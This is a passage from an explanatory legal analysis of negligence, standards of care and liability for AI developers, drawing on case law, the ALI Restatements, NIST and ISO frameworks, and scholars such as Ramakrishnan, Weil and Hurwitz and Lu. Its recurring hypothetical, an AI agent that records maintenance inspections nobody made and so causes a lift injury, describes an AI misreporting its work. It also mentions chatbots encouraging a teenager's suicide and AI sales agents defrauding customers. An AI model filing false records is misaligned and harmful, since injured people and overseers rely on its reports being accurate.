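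In that case, *AA v Persons Unknown*, hackers had locked a Canadian company's files and demanded $950,000 in bitcoin. The company's English insurer sought a type of injunction, available only over property, to stop anyone moving 96 of the bitcoins. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020), an official summary, records that Mr Justice Bryan drew on the Taskforce's reasoning. He applied a test from a 1965 case, which requires property to be definable, identifiable by third parties, capable of passing to them and reasonably permanent, and found that bitcoins met all four conditions. He recognised that the Taskforce's statement was not law but valued its "detailed and careful consideration", according to Bartlam, Widdup and colleagues (2020).

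He reached the conclusion only to the standard needed for an interim order, as SCL's *AA v Persons Unknown* points out, and the hackers were not in court to oppose it. The conclusion later became more secure. New Zealand's High Court cited the statement in 2020 when it held that the customers of a failed exchange had property in their cryptoassets. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories of personal property. The 2019 drafters had already taken that view of the common law, though Parliament was acting on the Law Commission's recommendations.

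The success owed a lot to the question, which had a yes-or-no answer. Bitcoins of the same kind are either all property or all not, and the 1965 case supplied a test. Some earlier judges had already treated bitcoins as property. Investors and exchanges wanted the answer to be yes, and few people had much to gain from arguing the opposite. In an AI injury case, by contrast, lawyers for each side will quote the passages of an expert statement that help their client.

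The 2019 drafters recognised this limit and declined to deal with areas in which "too many potential factual scenarios" would prevent a helpful answer. Reasonable care in developing AI is such an area, and the 2026 drafters usually responded that the outcome would depend on the facts.

The 2026 statement has one advantage over an ALI text because juries almost never hear negligence claims in England. The judge who reads the statement also decides whether the developer was careless, and gives reasons. However, the House of Lords held in *Qualcast v Haynes* (1959) that such findings are conclusions about particular facts and do not bind later judges. The trial judge in that case had felt bound by earlier decisions to find an employer negligent for not urging a foundry worker, who had burned his foot, to wear protective footwear. The 2026 statement is therefore more likely to repeat the 2019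 success on general points of law, such as whether an AI's own decision breaks the chain of causation, than on how much testing is enough.

### British Columbia's list of good practice

In Canada, the British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) comes closer to describing what a careful developer does. The institute, a law reform body partly funded by the provincial government, spent more than two years on the report. The committee behind it included lawyers, an engineer and a heart specialist. The committee kept fault as the basis of liability and wanted courts as well as legislatures to be able to adopt its recommendations.

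The committee described the standard of care as a "largely open playing field" for now, and used widely recognised elements of good practice to define part of it. For design, training and testing, these include good data, continuous risk assessment, independent validation, and the ability to log what the system does. Developers should also monitor and update their systems. Operators should follow the developer's recommendations, train their staff, maintain the system and keep records.

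The visitor's lawyer could use the list to ask specific questions, such as whether anyone outside the company validated the model and whether the agent's logs would have revealed the false record. The list also complements the English statement on updates, which are part of taking care in British Columbia and which, in England, may help to show that a duty exists. But a judge would still have to decide how much validation was reasonable for a model with thousands of uses.

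No reported Canadian decision appears to rely on the report, and the province's best-known AI ruling came two months before it. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misstatement and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not need an AI-specific standard, because the chatbot contradicted another page on the airline's website.

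## What courts do with written standards

British Columbia's list of good practice, like an ALI recommendation on testing, could reach an American jury through the judge's instructions or an expert witness. Either way, lawyers might say the list "sets the standard of care", but it becomes law only if a court adopts it.

Judges use Restatements to find the legal test, such as reasonable care or a reasonable alternative design. A technical standard, such as an engineering society's specification for ladders, usually serves as evidence of whether the defendant met that test. In the lift case, the judge would take the rule on reasonable care from the state's precedents, perhaps by way of a Restatement. The visitor's expert would then cite software testing standards to argue that the developer fell short. Jurors could reject those standards as too strict, but they would have to follow the judge's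 instruction on reasonable care.

Other legal rules determine how much weight a technical standard or an industry's usual practice carries as evidence. Courts have made most of these rules, and the ALI has written some.

### The tugs without radios

The leading case on industry custom began in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal up the coast to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. Four other tows put in there, partly because of a radio forecast that morning. A second forecast that evening predicted stronger winds, but neither tug's crew heard it. The only radios on board were the masters' own, and they weren't working. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

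In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though few companies in the business did so. Reasonable practice is usually common practice, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required." A radio was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of distant weather. Because the barges' pumps had also failed, the tug owner shared liability for the lost coal with the barges' owner and had to pay half the loss of the barges.

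Lawyers cite the case for the rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not define it. Hand decided it on narrower ground, because he found "no custom at all" about radios. One company supplied them and the rest left the matter to their crews. He reasoned that when some operators thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. That reasoning could matter a great deal for AI, where a few companies train the leading models and their practices differ. If one developer tests its agents for false maintenance records and another does not, the visitor could use the first company's practice as evidence against the second.

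### When breaking a statute is negligence

Jurors have less freedom when the written standard is a statute. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaching a safety law can establish carelessness by itself if the legislature meant the law to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm she suffered. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) traces the doctrine through three decisions of New York's highest court. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the court held that travelling at night without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), it excused pedestrians for walking on the wrong side of a road because the correct side was more dangerous. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), it held that a practitioner's lack of a medical licence did not prove that he had treated a patient carelessly.

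These cases suggest which AI statutes would help the visitor. If a state required developers to test agents for false safety records and the developer skipped the test, she could probably rely on the breach. If the law only required developers to publish a safety plan, failing to publish one would be more like the missing licence, because publishing a plan would not have made the agent's records more accurate.

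Breaking a statute hurts a developer's case much more than obeying one helps it. Courts generally treat a safety law as a minimum, so a company that has met every requirement may still have to do more. Legislatures can protect companies that comply, as Michigan's formerly did for makers of federally approved drugs, but courts seldom infer such protection.

The ALI took the same view of products. Under section 4 of the Third Restatement, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addressed. The jury may consider compliance, but it does not rule out a defect. Pennsylvania's courts go further and exclude evidence of compliance from strict liability claims about design. The state's Supreme Court upheld that approach in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), reasoning that the evidence shifts jurors' attention from the product to the manufacturer's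 conduct. A developer facing such a claim there might be unable to tell the jury that it had followed every industry standard, although it could in a negligence case.

### A survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lu, then a law student there, studied what courts do with standards in practice. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability", and for the names of standards bodies. They then reviewed the results by hand and kept the 107 cases in which the court had seriously discussed whether a standard was relevant. Although the survey is about technology, many of the cases concern ladders, forklifts, bicycle helmets and power lines, so it applies to AI mostly by analogy.

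Hurwitz and Lu found that a court's reaction often depended on what a party wanted the standard to prove. They distinguish seven uses:

| Point the party wants to prove | Example | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed a particular duty | *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022) | Industry and company standards were only evidence, but breaking a federal permit supported negligence per se |
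| The defendant was careless, or the product defective | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022) | Jurors could consider international standards as one factor among several |
| A safer design was possible | *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008) | An expert could rely on a standard that appeared after the machine was made |
| The industry knew of the danger | *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) | A 1975 standard did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974 |
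| The user was at fault | *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003) | Jurors could not see a standard on hammers, because they might think it bound the user |
| The company misled its customers | *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023) | An expert could testify that the company advertised compliance without testing for it |
| The defendant deserves punishment | *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015) | Compliance defeated a claim for punitive damages |

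Courts also asked who wrote the standard and for whom. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), a federal judge in Wisconsin rejected a claimant's use of federal workplace safety rules against a manufacturer because the rules bind employers. Other courts have admitted the same rules where they describe a safety feature of the product. An AI developer could raise the *Noskowiak* objection if the visitor's expert relied on a standard for companies that deploy AI systems.

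The survey's main finding is that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case, and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself. The exceptions come mostly from legislation. Much of the dispute is over what jurors may hear, which Hurwitz and Lu call their most surprising result. Before an expert testifies, the judge may have to decide whether the expert's method is reliable, and a recognised standard can help show that it is. But the expert must do more than mention the standard. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), a federal judge excluded an expert on warnings who had referred to a safety standard but never applied it. Other judges have admitted experts who cited no standard and left the jury to decide how much that mattered.

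The finding agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and later doctrine, but the survey adds less support than its 107 cases might suggest. Hurwitz and Lu do not report how often a party that had complied won or lost, so "almost never" is their judgment from reading the cases, not a measured rate. They acknowledge that the collection is incomplete and too small for statistical modelling. Like the evidence on alternative designs, the collection leaves out claims that lawyers turned away or settled, and compliance may have determined many of those outcomes.

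After summarising the cases, the researchers gave ChatGPT the material and a detailed outline, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it draft the survey and the discussion of AI, which they then revised. They disclose several of their prompts, including one in which they warned ChatGPT of a false citation and told it to find the error. At least one error seems to have survived, in a footnote that combines a Pennsylvania decision and a federal decision from New York into a single Michigan case. The main finding does not depend on that footnote, but a lawyer should check the individual cases before citing them.

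### Character.AI and Tesla

Hurwitz and Lu discuss two AI disputes in which standards could matter. One is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a fourteen-year-old's suicide. Engineers have standards for mechanical hazards, but it is unclear which standards apply when the danger comes from a user's emotional attachment to a chatbot, or what counts as industry practice when a few young companies set it.

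If a company adds safeguards after someone sues, claimants generally cannot use them to prove carelessness, because allowing this could discourage repairs. They may use them to prove another disputed point, such as that a safeguard was feasible. If a chatbot company argued that reliable age checks were impossible, the claimant could point to the checks the company introduced a year later.

The other dispute concerns Tesla and J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE that classifies driving automation by level. At level 2, the driver must supervise the car at all times. In the suit over Naibel Benavides's death, Tesla wanted to use J3016 to show that its system was only level 2, and the claimants asked the judge to exclude the standard as prejudicial. The judge allowed it, and the jury still found Tesla one-third responsible. One would expect that outcome from the survey, although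 nobody knows how much weight the jurors gave the standard.

In a separate class action over Tesla's marketing of "Full Self-Driving", the parties dispute whether the company's statements implied a higher level of automation than its cars had. J3016 helps to establish what those statements meant to buyers, so the classification Tesla used to argue that drivers had to pay attention could also help customers argue that it oversold the system.

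### What an AI jury could see

The best-known general document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in 2023. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The voluntary framework describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. The visitor's expert could use it to explain what a competent testing process looks like, but it sets no minimum level of performance for an agent that records inspections.

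ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can be certified as meeting them. Certification is evidence that the company has a system for dealing with risk, not that a particular model is safe. The visitor's lawyer would ask for the records behind the certificate, to see whether anyone had considered the risk of false maintenance entries.

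Developers also publish their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These focus on extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so they would add little to a case about a lift. The test results that developers publish with new models could be more useful. If these showed that an agent sometimes reported checks it had not made, the visitor could use them to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

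A company's own promises can also count against it. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, warns that claimants may present ambitious public statements about best practice as a standard the company set for itself and then failed to meet. She advises companies to keep their AI policies realistic and follow them. Hurwitz and Lu's cases suggest that such promises are stronger as evidence than as a source of legal duty. To find a duty, courts usually require proof that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. The visitor had probably never heard of the developer's policy, but she could still show it to the jury as evidence of what the developer considered careful.

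The newest documents will come from the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the accord is voluntary, breaking its commitments would not make a company negligent per se.

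Timing would also limit the accord's use in older cases. If the lift fell in 2026, the developer would object that standards from 2027 could not show what it should have known. *Fillingane* supports that objection, but under *Sappington* the visitor could still use the later standards to show that a particular control had been feasible. An auditor's report might help her more than the standards, because it would describe what the company did.

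### Does NIST's framework already define reasonable care?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that the companies developing the most advanced models are in effect already legally bound to follow NIST's recommendations. They start from the tugboat case, in which the court asked what was reasonable instead of what was common. NIST consulted widely on its framework and has a reputation for being even-handed, so its recommendations are presumably reasonable. The leading companies have acknowledged that their work carries serious risks, and they can afford precautions. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, companies also agreed to help develop and adopt shared safety standards, such as NIST's framework.

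In its supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests preparing a plan for halting work on a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without such a plan breaches its duty and is liable for any harm that follows. They cite evidence from 2024 that many companies lacked one.

Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests that courts treat a voluntary standard as some evidence of reasonable care and ask whether it suits the defendant and the risk. Industry practice is persuasive largely because it reflects accumulated experience, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards were written before most of that experience existed. The NIST framework's flexibility also helps defendants. It invites organisations to use it as best suits their needs and resources, so a company that left out part of it can argue that it was still following the framework.

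*The T.J. Hooper* does not make an outside body's standards binding. Hand refused to let tug owners decide what reasonable care required, but he kept that decision for the courts. A court could well find a developer careless for having no plan to halt a dangerous project, because a plan costs little and the danger is grave. NIST's recommendation would only be supporting evidence. The claimant would also have to show that a plan would have prevented her injury. In the lift case, a plan would have made no difference unless the developer had discovered the false records and judged the risk unacceptable.

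Elsewhere in the same paper, Kierans and colleagues claim more modestly, and rightly, that courts can use voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice without being bound by them. Hurwitz and Lu see a risk that judges may instead accept compliance with NIST's framework or an ISO certificate as sufficient, to avoid an open-ended inquiry. Developers would then have a defence much like the one Hand denied the tug owners.

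### How the ALI reduced the weight of medical custom

A Restatement can say whether an industry's usual practice binds the jury or merely informs it, because that is a question of law. The ALI recently answered it for medicine, long the main exception to the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* that custom does not bind the jury. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters 2024) identifies two main justifications for letting doctors' custom set their standard of care: jurors lack the knowledge to condemn what most doctors do, and doctors can be trusted to put patients before profit. Arizona's Supreme Court relied on the second in 1985 to explain why doctors could set their own standard and car engineers could not.

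The American Law Institute's members approved a new Restatement on medical malpractice in May 2024. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as quoted by the Healthcare Perspectives Blog. Custom remains relevant but no longer binds the jury. If most doctors in a field skip a cheap and useful test, a doctor sued for skipping it would have a complete defence under the traditional rule. Under section 5, the patient could still win if experts testified that competent doctors regard the omission as unacceptable.

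Peters, who advised on the project and strongly supports the new rule, gives evidence that usual care can fall well short of competent care. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict blood sugar control reduces diabetes complications, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. He adds that the old rule exposed doctors who adopted better treatments early to liability, because they had departed from custom.

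The ALI was again choosing a rule on which courts were divided. By 2000, according to Peters, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine others had endorsed a reasonable physician standard, together about 40% of all jurisdictions. Nebraska's Supreme Court still defined the standard by customary practice in 2018. A 2023 memorandum to the ALI's Council found a majority for the newer approach, but only by counting states' pattern jury instructions. Peters also argues that many courts that claim to follow custom instead let experts testify about what was acceptable. This majority is therefore as hard to count as the one for the reasonable alternative design. The ALI had also changed its own position, having endorsed custom as the measure for professionals in earlier volumes of the third Restatement.

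*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that the new Restatement embraces practice guidelines based on medical evidence but leaves open what courts should do about guidelines of uneven quality. The same problem would arise if an ALI text on AI encouraged courts to consider technical frameworks. Judges would need a way to tell a well-tested standard from one that an industry wrote mainly to protect itself.

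An American Law Institute (ALI) text on AI could also state how much weight developers' own practices deserve. The ALI's participant lists show that the drafters are familiar with this question. Nora Freeman Engstrom and Michael Green, two of the Reporters on medical malpractice, are taking part in the AI project, and Geistfeld took part in the malpractice project.

The reasons courts deferred to doctors apply only partly to AI developers. Jurors may find model training as hard to judge as surgery. But no licensing board can discipline an AI engineer for bad practice, and AI companies compete for customers much as car makers do. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to be less willing to defer to AI companies than they were to doctors.

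Even the newer medical test would be hard to apply to AI developers. A patient can look for an expert among thousands of doctors with no connection to the defendant. If the test were what similar developers regard as competent, the visitor would have to find her expert among the few companies that train comparable models. Many qualified people would work for the defendant or a competitor, or would have signed confidentiality agreements when they left.

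## What duties a text on AI could state

The ALI's malpractice Restatement sets out how courts should judge a doctor's care. Drafters of a text on AI have to decide first whether a developer's care should matter at all. Under strict liability, the developer would owe compensation to the visitor who broke her leg in the falling lift no matter how many tests the developer had run, so there would be no standard of care to define.

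According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and he would keep it as the foundation. Other scholars would replace or supplement it with strict liability, products liability or rules modelled on professional malpractice.

### Who should pay for risks worth taking

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In related papers, which Ramakrishnan criticises at length, Weil favours strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule courts apply to blasting. He argues that negligence depends on whether a developer took precautions, so a developer that took every known precaution would not be liable for releasing a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody could predict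 or prevent. He adds that a claimant who shows the developer skipped a test must also show the test would have prevented her injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model reached its decision.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts also require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease.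 A federal appeals court allowed the inference that the overdose caused the disease, because doctors avoid overdoses to prevent that kind of harm.

These replies address only part of Weil's argument. The Pennsylvania case was about drugs that nobody should take, whereas a foundation model may help millions of people. If its benefits outweigh a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, a jury that followed Learned Hand's formula would find the release reasonable and the injured person would bear her own loss, but Weil would make the developer pay. The disagreement is therefore largely about who should bear the cost of risks that are worth taking.

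Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that the developer would pay for the harm its AI does without earning most of the value of the good. Suppose a medical chatbot helps 10,000 people recognise a serious illness and gives ten others a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. The developer would have to compensate the ten, while the 10,000 would pay only the ordinary subscription. It could cut its losses by making the chatbot refuse medical questions, and then nobody would get the help. Weil's answer is that governments should subsidise AI that benefits outsiders. But a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block each risky answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target subsidies finely enough to change that.

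Drafters could confine strict liability to the most dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but existing doctrine makes even that difficult. Section 20 of the ALI's volume on physical and emotional harm does not treat activities in common usage as abnormally dangerous, and more developers will soon have models with powerful hacking skills. Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to users. A legislature could ignore these obstacles, but it would still have to decide whether finding flaws in other people's software counts as abnormally dangerous, and how sophisticated the software must be.

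Strict liability may also do little to deter a disaster the developer could not pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of the disaster. A $50 million programme leaves a 0.5% risk, and a $200 million programme leaves 0.1%. Under Hand's formula, even the $200 million programme is worth buying, because it costs $150 million more than the $50 million one and reduces expected harm by $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion). But the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic programme to the $50 million one would cost it $40 million and cut its own expected loss by only $25 million, so it would stay with the basic one.

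A developer that takes enough care is not liable in negligence, and Ramakrishnan argues that this gives it a reason to take more care. On his figures, whether that reason is strong enough depends on where a jury would set the standard. If the middle programme counts as reasonable care, the developer can spend an extra $40 million to remove its whole expected loss of $50 million. If only the $200 million programme counts, removing that loss would take an extra $190 million, and the developer would do better to risk liability. When the possible harm far exceeds a company's wealth, a demanding standard could therefore produce less safety than a moderate one.

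In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects to strict liability because of the cost of insurance. Many scholars favour strict liability because an opaque model makes carelessness hard to prove, but Geistfeld thinks they overlook what it would cost the people it is meant to protect. Suppose an AI service injures a customer who needs $20,000 of treatment. Her health insurer would have paid, and she already pays premiums for that cover. If the developer is strictly liable, it buys insurance against the same $20,000 and raises its prices to cover the premium, so the customer pays twice to insure against one injury. Geistfeld accepts that this could be worthwhile if strict liability made accidents rare enough.

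His argument is strongest for customers with good insurance. The visitor in the lift buys nothing from the developer, so she gains from wider liability without paying higher prices for the model. Health insurance also wouldn't compensate her for pain. Duplication would cost less where health insurers recovered their payouts from the developer and lowered premiums as a result.

### Products, employees and professionals

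Ramakrishnan considers Catherine Sharkey probably the most prominent advocate of products liability for AI. She argues that claimants could show a model was defective by pointing to the developer's choices, such as how it cleaned the training data or tested the model. Claimants in products cases can also sue everyone in the chain of distribution. Courts may accept the approach, since the judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as a product and some appeal courts have done the same with other software.

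Ramakrishnan is open to products liability as a supplement but thinks it would leave gaps. It applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, so it would not cover harm from a model stolen from its developer or from an agent the developer is using internally. The usual test for a defective design also fits some complaints badly. An automated process finds a model's internal numbers by trial and error, so a claimant may be complaining about too little testing rather than a design decision. If an employee overlooked a warning about a dangerous user, a different model design might not have helped.

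He also worries that products liability protects buyers better than strangers. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a bombing victim's claim against a fertiliser manufacturer failed partly because the fertiliser was no more dangerous than a farmer would expect. A court could similarly reject a cyberattack victim's claim because the model did what its user wanted. Claimants can usually plead negligence as well, but the outcome of one claim can limit the other. In 1998 a California appeal court held that a jury could not find that a car's design had no defects and also that its maker had designed it negligently. Sharkey herself has since argued, with Kenneth Abraham, for a mixture of rules that depends on the kind of AI harm.

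Other scholars would treat an AI model like an employee and hold the developer liable whenever the model does something that would be careless in a person. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is safe. If the chatbot made up the answer, a court might call it careless. If it copied the answer from a faulty database that the developer supplied, it behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape this form of liability even though the developer may well be at fault. He concludes that courts should look at the developer's conduct directly.

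Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also favours negligence, but he doubts that reasonable care is the best measure, because experts have tried for years to define reasonable software development and still disagree sharply. He suggests that judging developers by the customary care of their field, as the law has traditionally judged doctors, may suit AI better while practices are changing quickly. Under this test, a developer that followed a recognised minority approach would not be careless. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, which would make those practices public. Claimants could still win when a practice was plainly unacceptable.

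But Choi also points out that successful AI companies use fairly similar methods, which weakens his claim that the field is too divided for one standard. His proposal would give AI companies much of the deference that the ALI has just withdrawn from doctors. A few companies train the leading models, so they could lower the standard by all skipping the same precaution.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing individual AI engineers. They would need approved training, would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards, and could lose their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum. She cites the hundreds of AI tools built to diagnose or predict Covid-19, some in as little as four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some of them. Under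 her proposal, such errors would be malpractice.

Licensing might give an engineer more power to resist a rushed release, but a court cannot create a licensing board, and the ALI could only recommend one to legislatures. Courts could also find it hard to assign blame to individuals when hundreds of people work on one model. And if only engineers owed the duty, a company might move risky work to contractors, a danger Choi mentions when discussing employers' liability.

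Both ALI Reporters have written against broad strict liability, so the ALI's text will probably keep a large role for care. Its drafters would then have to say what care requires at each stage, from the first tests to everyday use.

### Duties through a model's life

| Stage | Duty a text could state | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Test for foreseeable harmful behaviour, including behaviour that cheap changes to the model could bring out | Common practice, but no settled amount |
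| Release | Choose a form of release that suits the danger | Some developers do this; a duty to withhold a model's weights is a proposal |
| Security | Protect the weights from thieves and disloyal employees | Close analogies in case law |
| Internal use | Contain and supervise models inside the company | General duty of care; particular measures are proposals |
| Monitoring after release | Look for misuse and users in danger, and fix known faults | Common practice for hosted models; unsettled as a legal duty |
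| Warnings | Tell deployers about known failures and unsuitable uses | Well established for other products |
| Deployment | Test the system where it will operate, and check its output when mistakes could injure | Ordinary negligence |

In principle, developers dispute the duty to test less than any other. Ramakrishnan finds that when claimants sue over a model's dangerous behaviour, developers reply that they took reasonable precautions, not that the behaviour was impossible to prevent. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to release a model before Google's. OpenAI replies that it tested thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. A duty to test would not resolve this dispute unless the text also addressed how long testing should last or what results should delay a release.

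A developer also cannot discover everything a model can do before release. Modest further training or better tools can make the model much more capable, and users may find the most effective ways to use it only later. Fathom, an AI policy advocacy group, warns that jurors may have to judge, ten years later, which tests a company should have run when the field was new. A dated expert text could help with both problems by recording what careful developers knew at the time.

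A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and withdraw access. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone with modest skill can train away the safeguards. A text could therefore require developers to test how an open model behaves with its safeguards removed. Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected users, such as organisations that protect critical infrastructure, early or special access to powerful models, so a court could find that staged release is feasible. But open weights also let independent researchers study how a model works, and they reduce the power of a few large companies. As similar models spread, publishing another one will add less danger and may help defenders more than attackers. A flat ban on publishing weights would therefore become outdated, and no court has yet recognised one.

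The case for a duty to protect model weights is stronger. Robert Stevens died in the anthrax attacks of 2001, and his widow alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against theft and criminal misuse. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a fairly close analogy, though courts might resist extending the duty to a model that can only write persuasive emails. Data breaches are a more ordinary comparison. Fathom notes that claimants in those cases rely on failures such as missing firewalls, weak encryption and known flaws left unrepaired, and a text could list similar basic protections for model weights.

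Security also includes choosing who gets a copy of the model. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer should be liable for negligence if it gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking the tester's staff, and one of them steals it. The same general duty covers models that a company uses only internally. There are very few cases on internal AI use, so any list of required controls would be the drafters' own proposal.

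Monitoring is harder to defend as a legal duty because, as Choi explains, people usually have no duty to stop others from doing harm. There are exceptions when the defendant has custody of the wrongdoer or has increased the danger. A company that hosts a chatbot has some control over its users, and many developers already run automated checks and have staff review suspicious patterns. Ramakrishnan imagines a woman who tells one model that she is suicidal and, a week later, asks another model on the same website about tall buildings nearby. He thinks the developer's liability should depend on whether it should have connected the two conversations, not on which model she used. Connecting them requires the company to keep and examine private messages, so a text would also have to weigh users' privacy.

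The duty to warn rests on much older law. Courts often presume that a person would have followed an adequate warning, so claimants don't have to prove it. In the lift case, if the developer knew that its agent sometimes recorded inspections that nobody had made, it should have warned the software company that built the maintenance product. The duty has limits. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer of a sound component liable for dangers in other companies' products, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknowable risks. A developer would have a similar objection to a duty to warn about every possible use of a general-purpose model.

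The deployer usually knows the setting best. Ramakrishnan describes a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He would hold the university responsible for a patient's misdiagnosis, but not the developer, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. For the warehouse operator, reasonable checks might include having a person inspect some of the cables the agent had passed. This is ordinary negligence applied to a new tool, and drafters could state it with little risk of Scalia's objection.

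### Two changes to negligence

Ramakrishnan concedes that existing negligence law would leave some victims without a remedy. If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer's loss is purely financial, and courts allow negligence claims for such losses only in narrow circumstances. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for negligence over an inaccurate audit report because the lender had no special relationship with them. Similar limits apply to emotional distress, so a child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations might also have no negligence claim.

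Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The duty would cover fraud by an AI sales agent without making developers responsible for every financial or emotional loss. For instance, the users who grieved when OpenAI withdrew a model they were attached to would have no claim. The closest authority is probably *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed fraud victims to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee who had cheated them. The bank allegedly had reason to suspect him. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrongdoing than the bank was, because it made the agent.

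He also points to companies' voluntary promises to governments to guard against such behaviour. This argument is weaker, as he partly admits, because few victims will have relied on those promises. Courts would also have to decide what a model "intended", which he thinks is possible whenever an agent pursues goals. A larger obstacle for the ALI is that its project covers only bodily injury and property damage, and most of the gaps this wider duty would fill lie outside that scope.

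Ramakrishnan's other proposal, a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would make it easier to prove that a developer was careless. A claimant normally needs evidence of carelessness, which may mean hiring experts and searching company records. Under the doctrine, evidence that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough to reach the jury, which could infer carelessness without further proof but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Judges already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence.

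Drafters would need to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a person, or that violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or the public. Under this definition, a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to kill himself would have malfunctioned. A chatbot might not have malfunctioned if a lawyer researching AI liability asked it about suicide methods and then used the answer to harm himself.

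The doctrine would particularly help claimants who cannot find an expert, because even specialists outside the leading companies may own shares in them or rely on them for access to models. It also avoids part of the "perfection tax" that worries Geistfeld, since a careful developer could still defend itself by showing the jury what it did. But jurors may find a shocking transcript more persuasive than an explanation of error rates, so some careful developers would probably settle.

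### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Liability can discourage the testing that a standard of care is supposed to promote. If a developer finds a danger, its records can help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this to toxic-substance litigation, where manufacturers have had similar reasons not to study their products. He thinks the problem is worse for AI because there is no comparable regulator to require the research and the public depends heavily on the companies to discover the risks.

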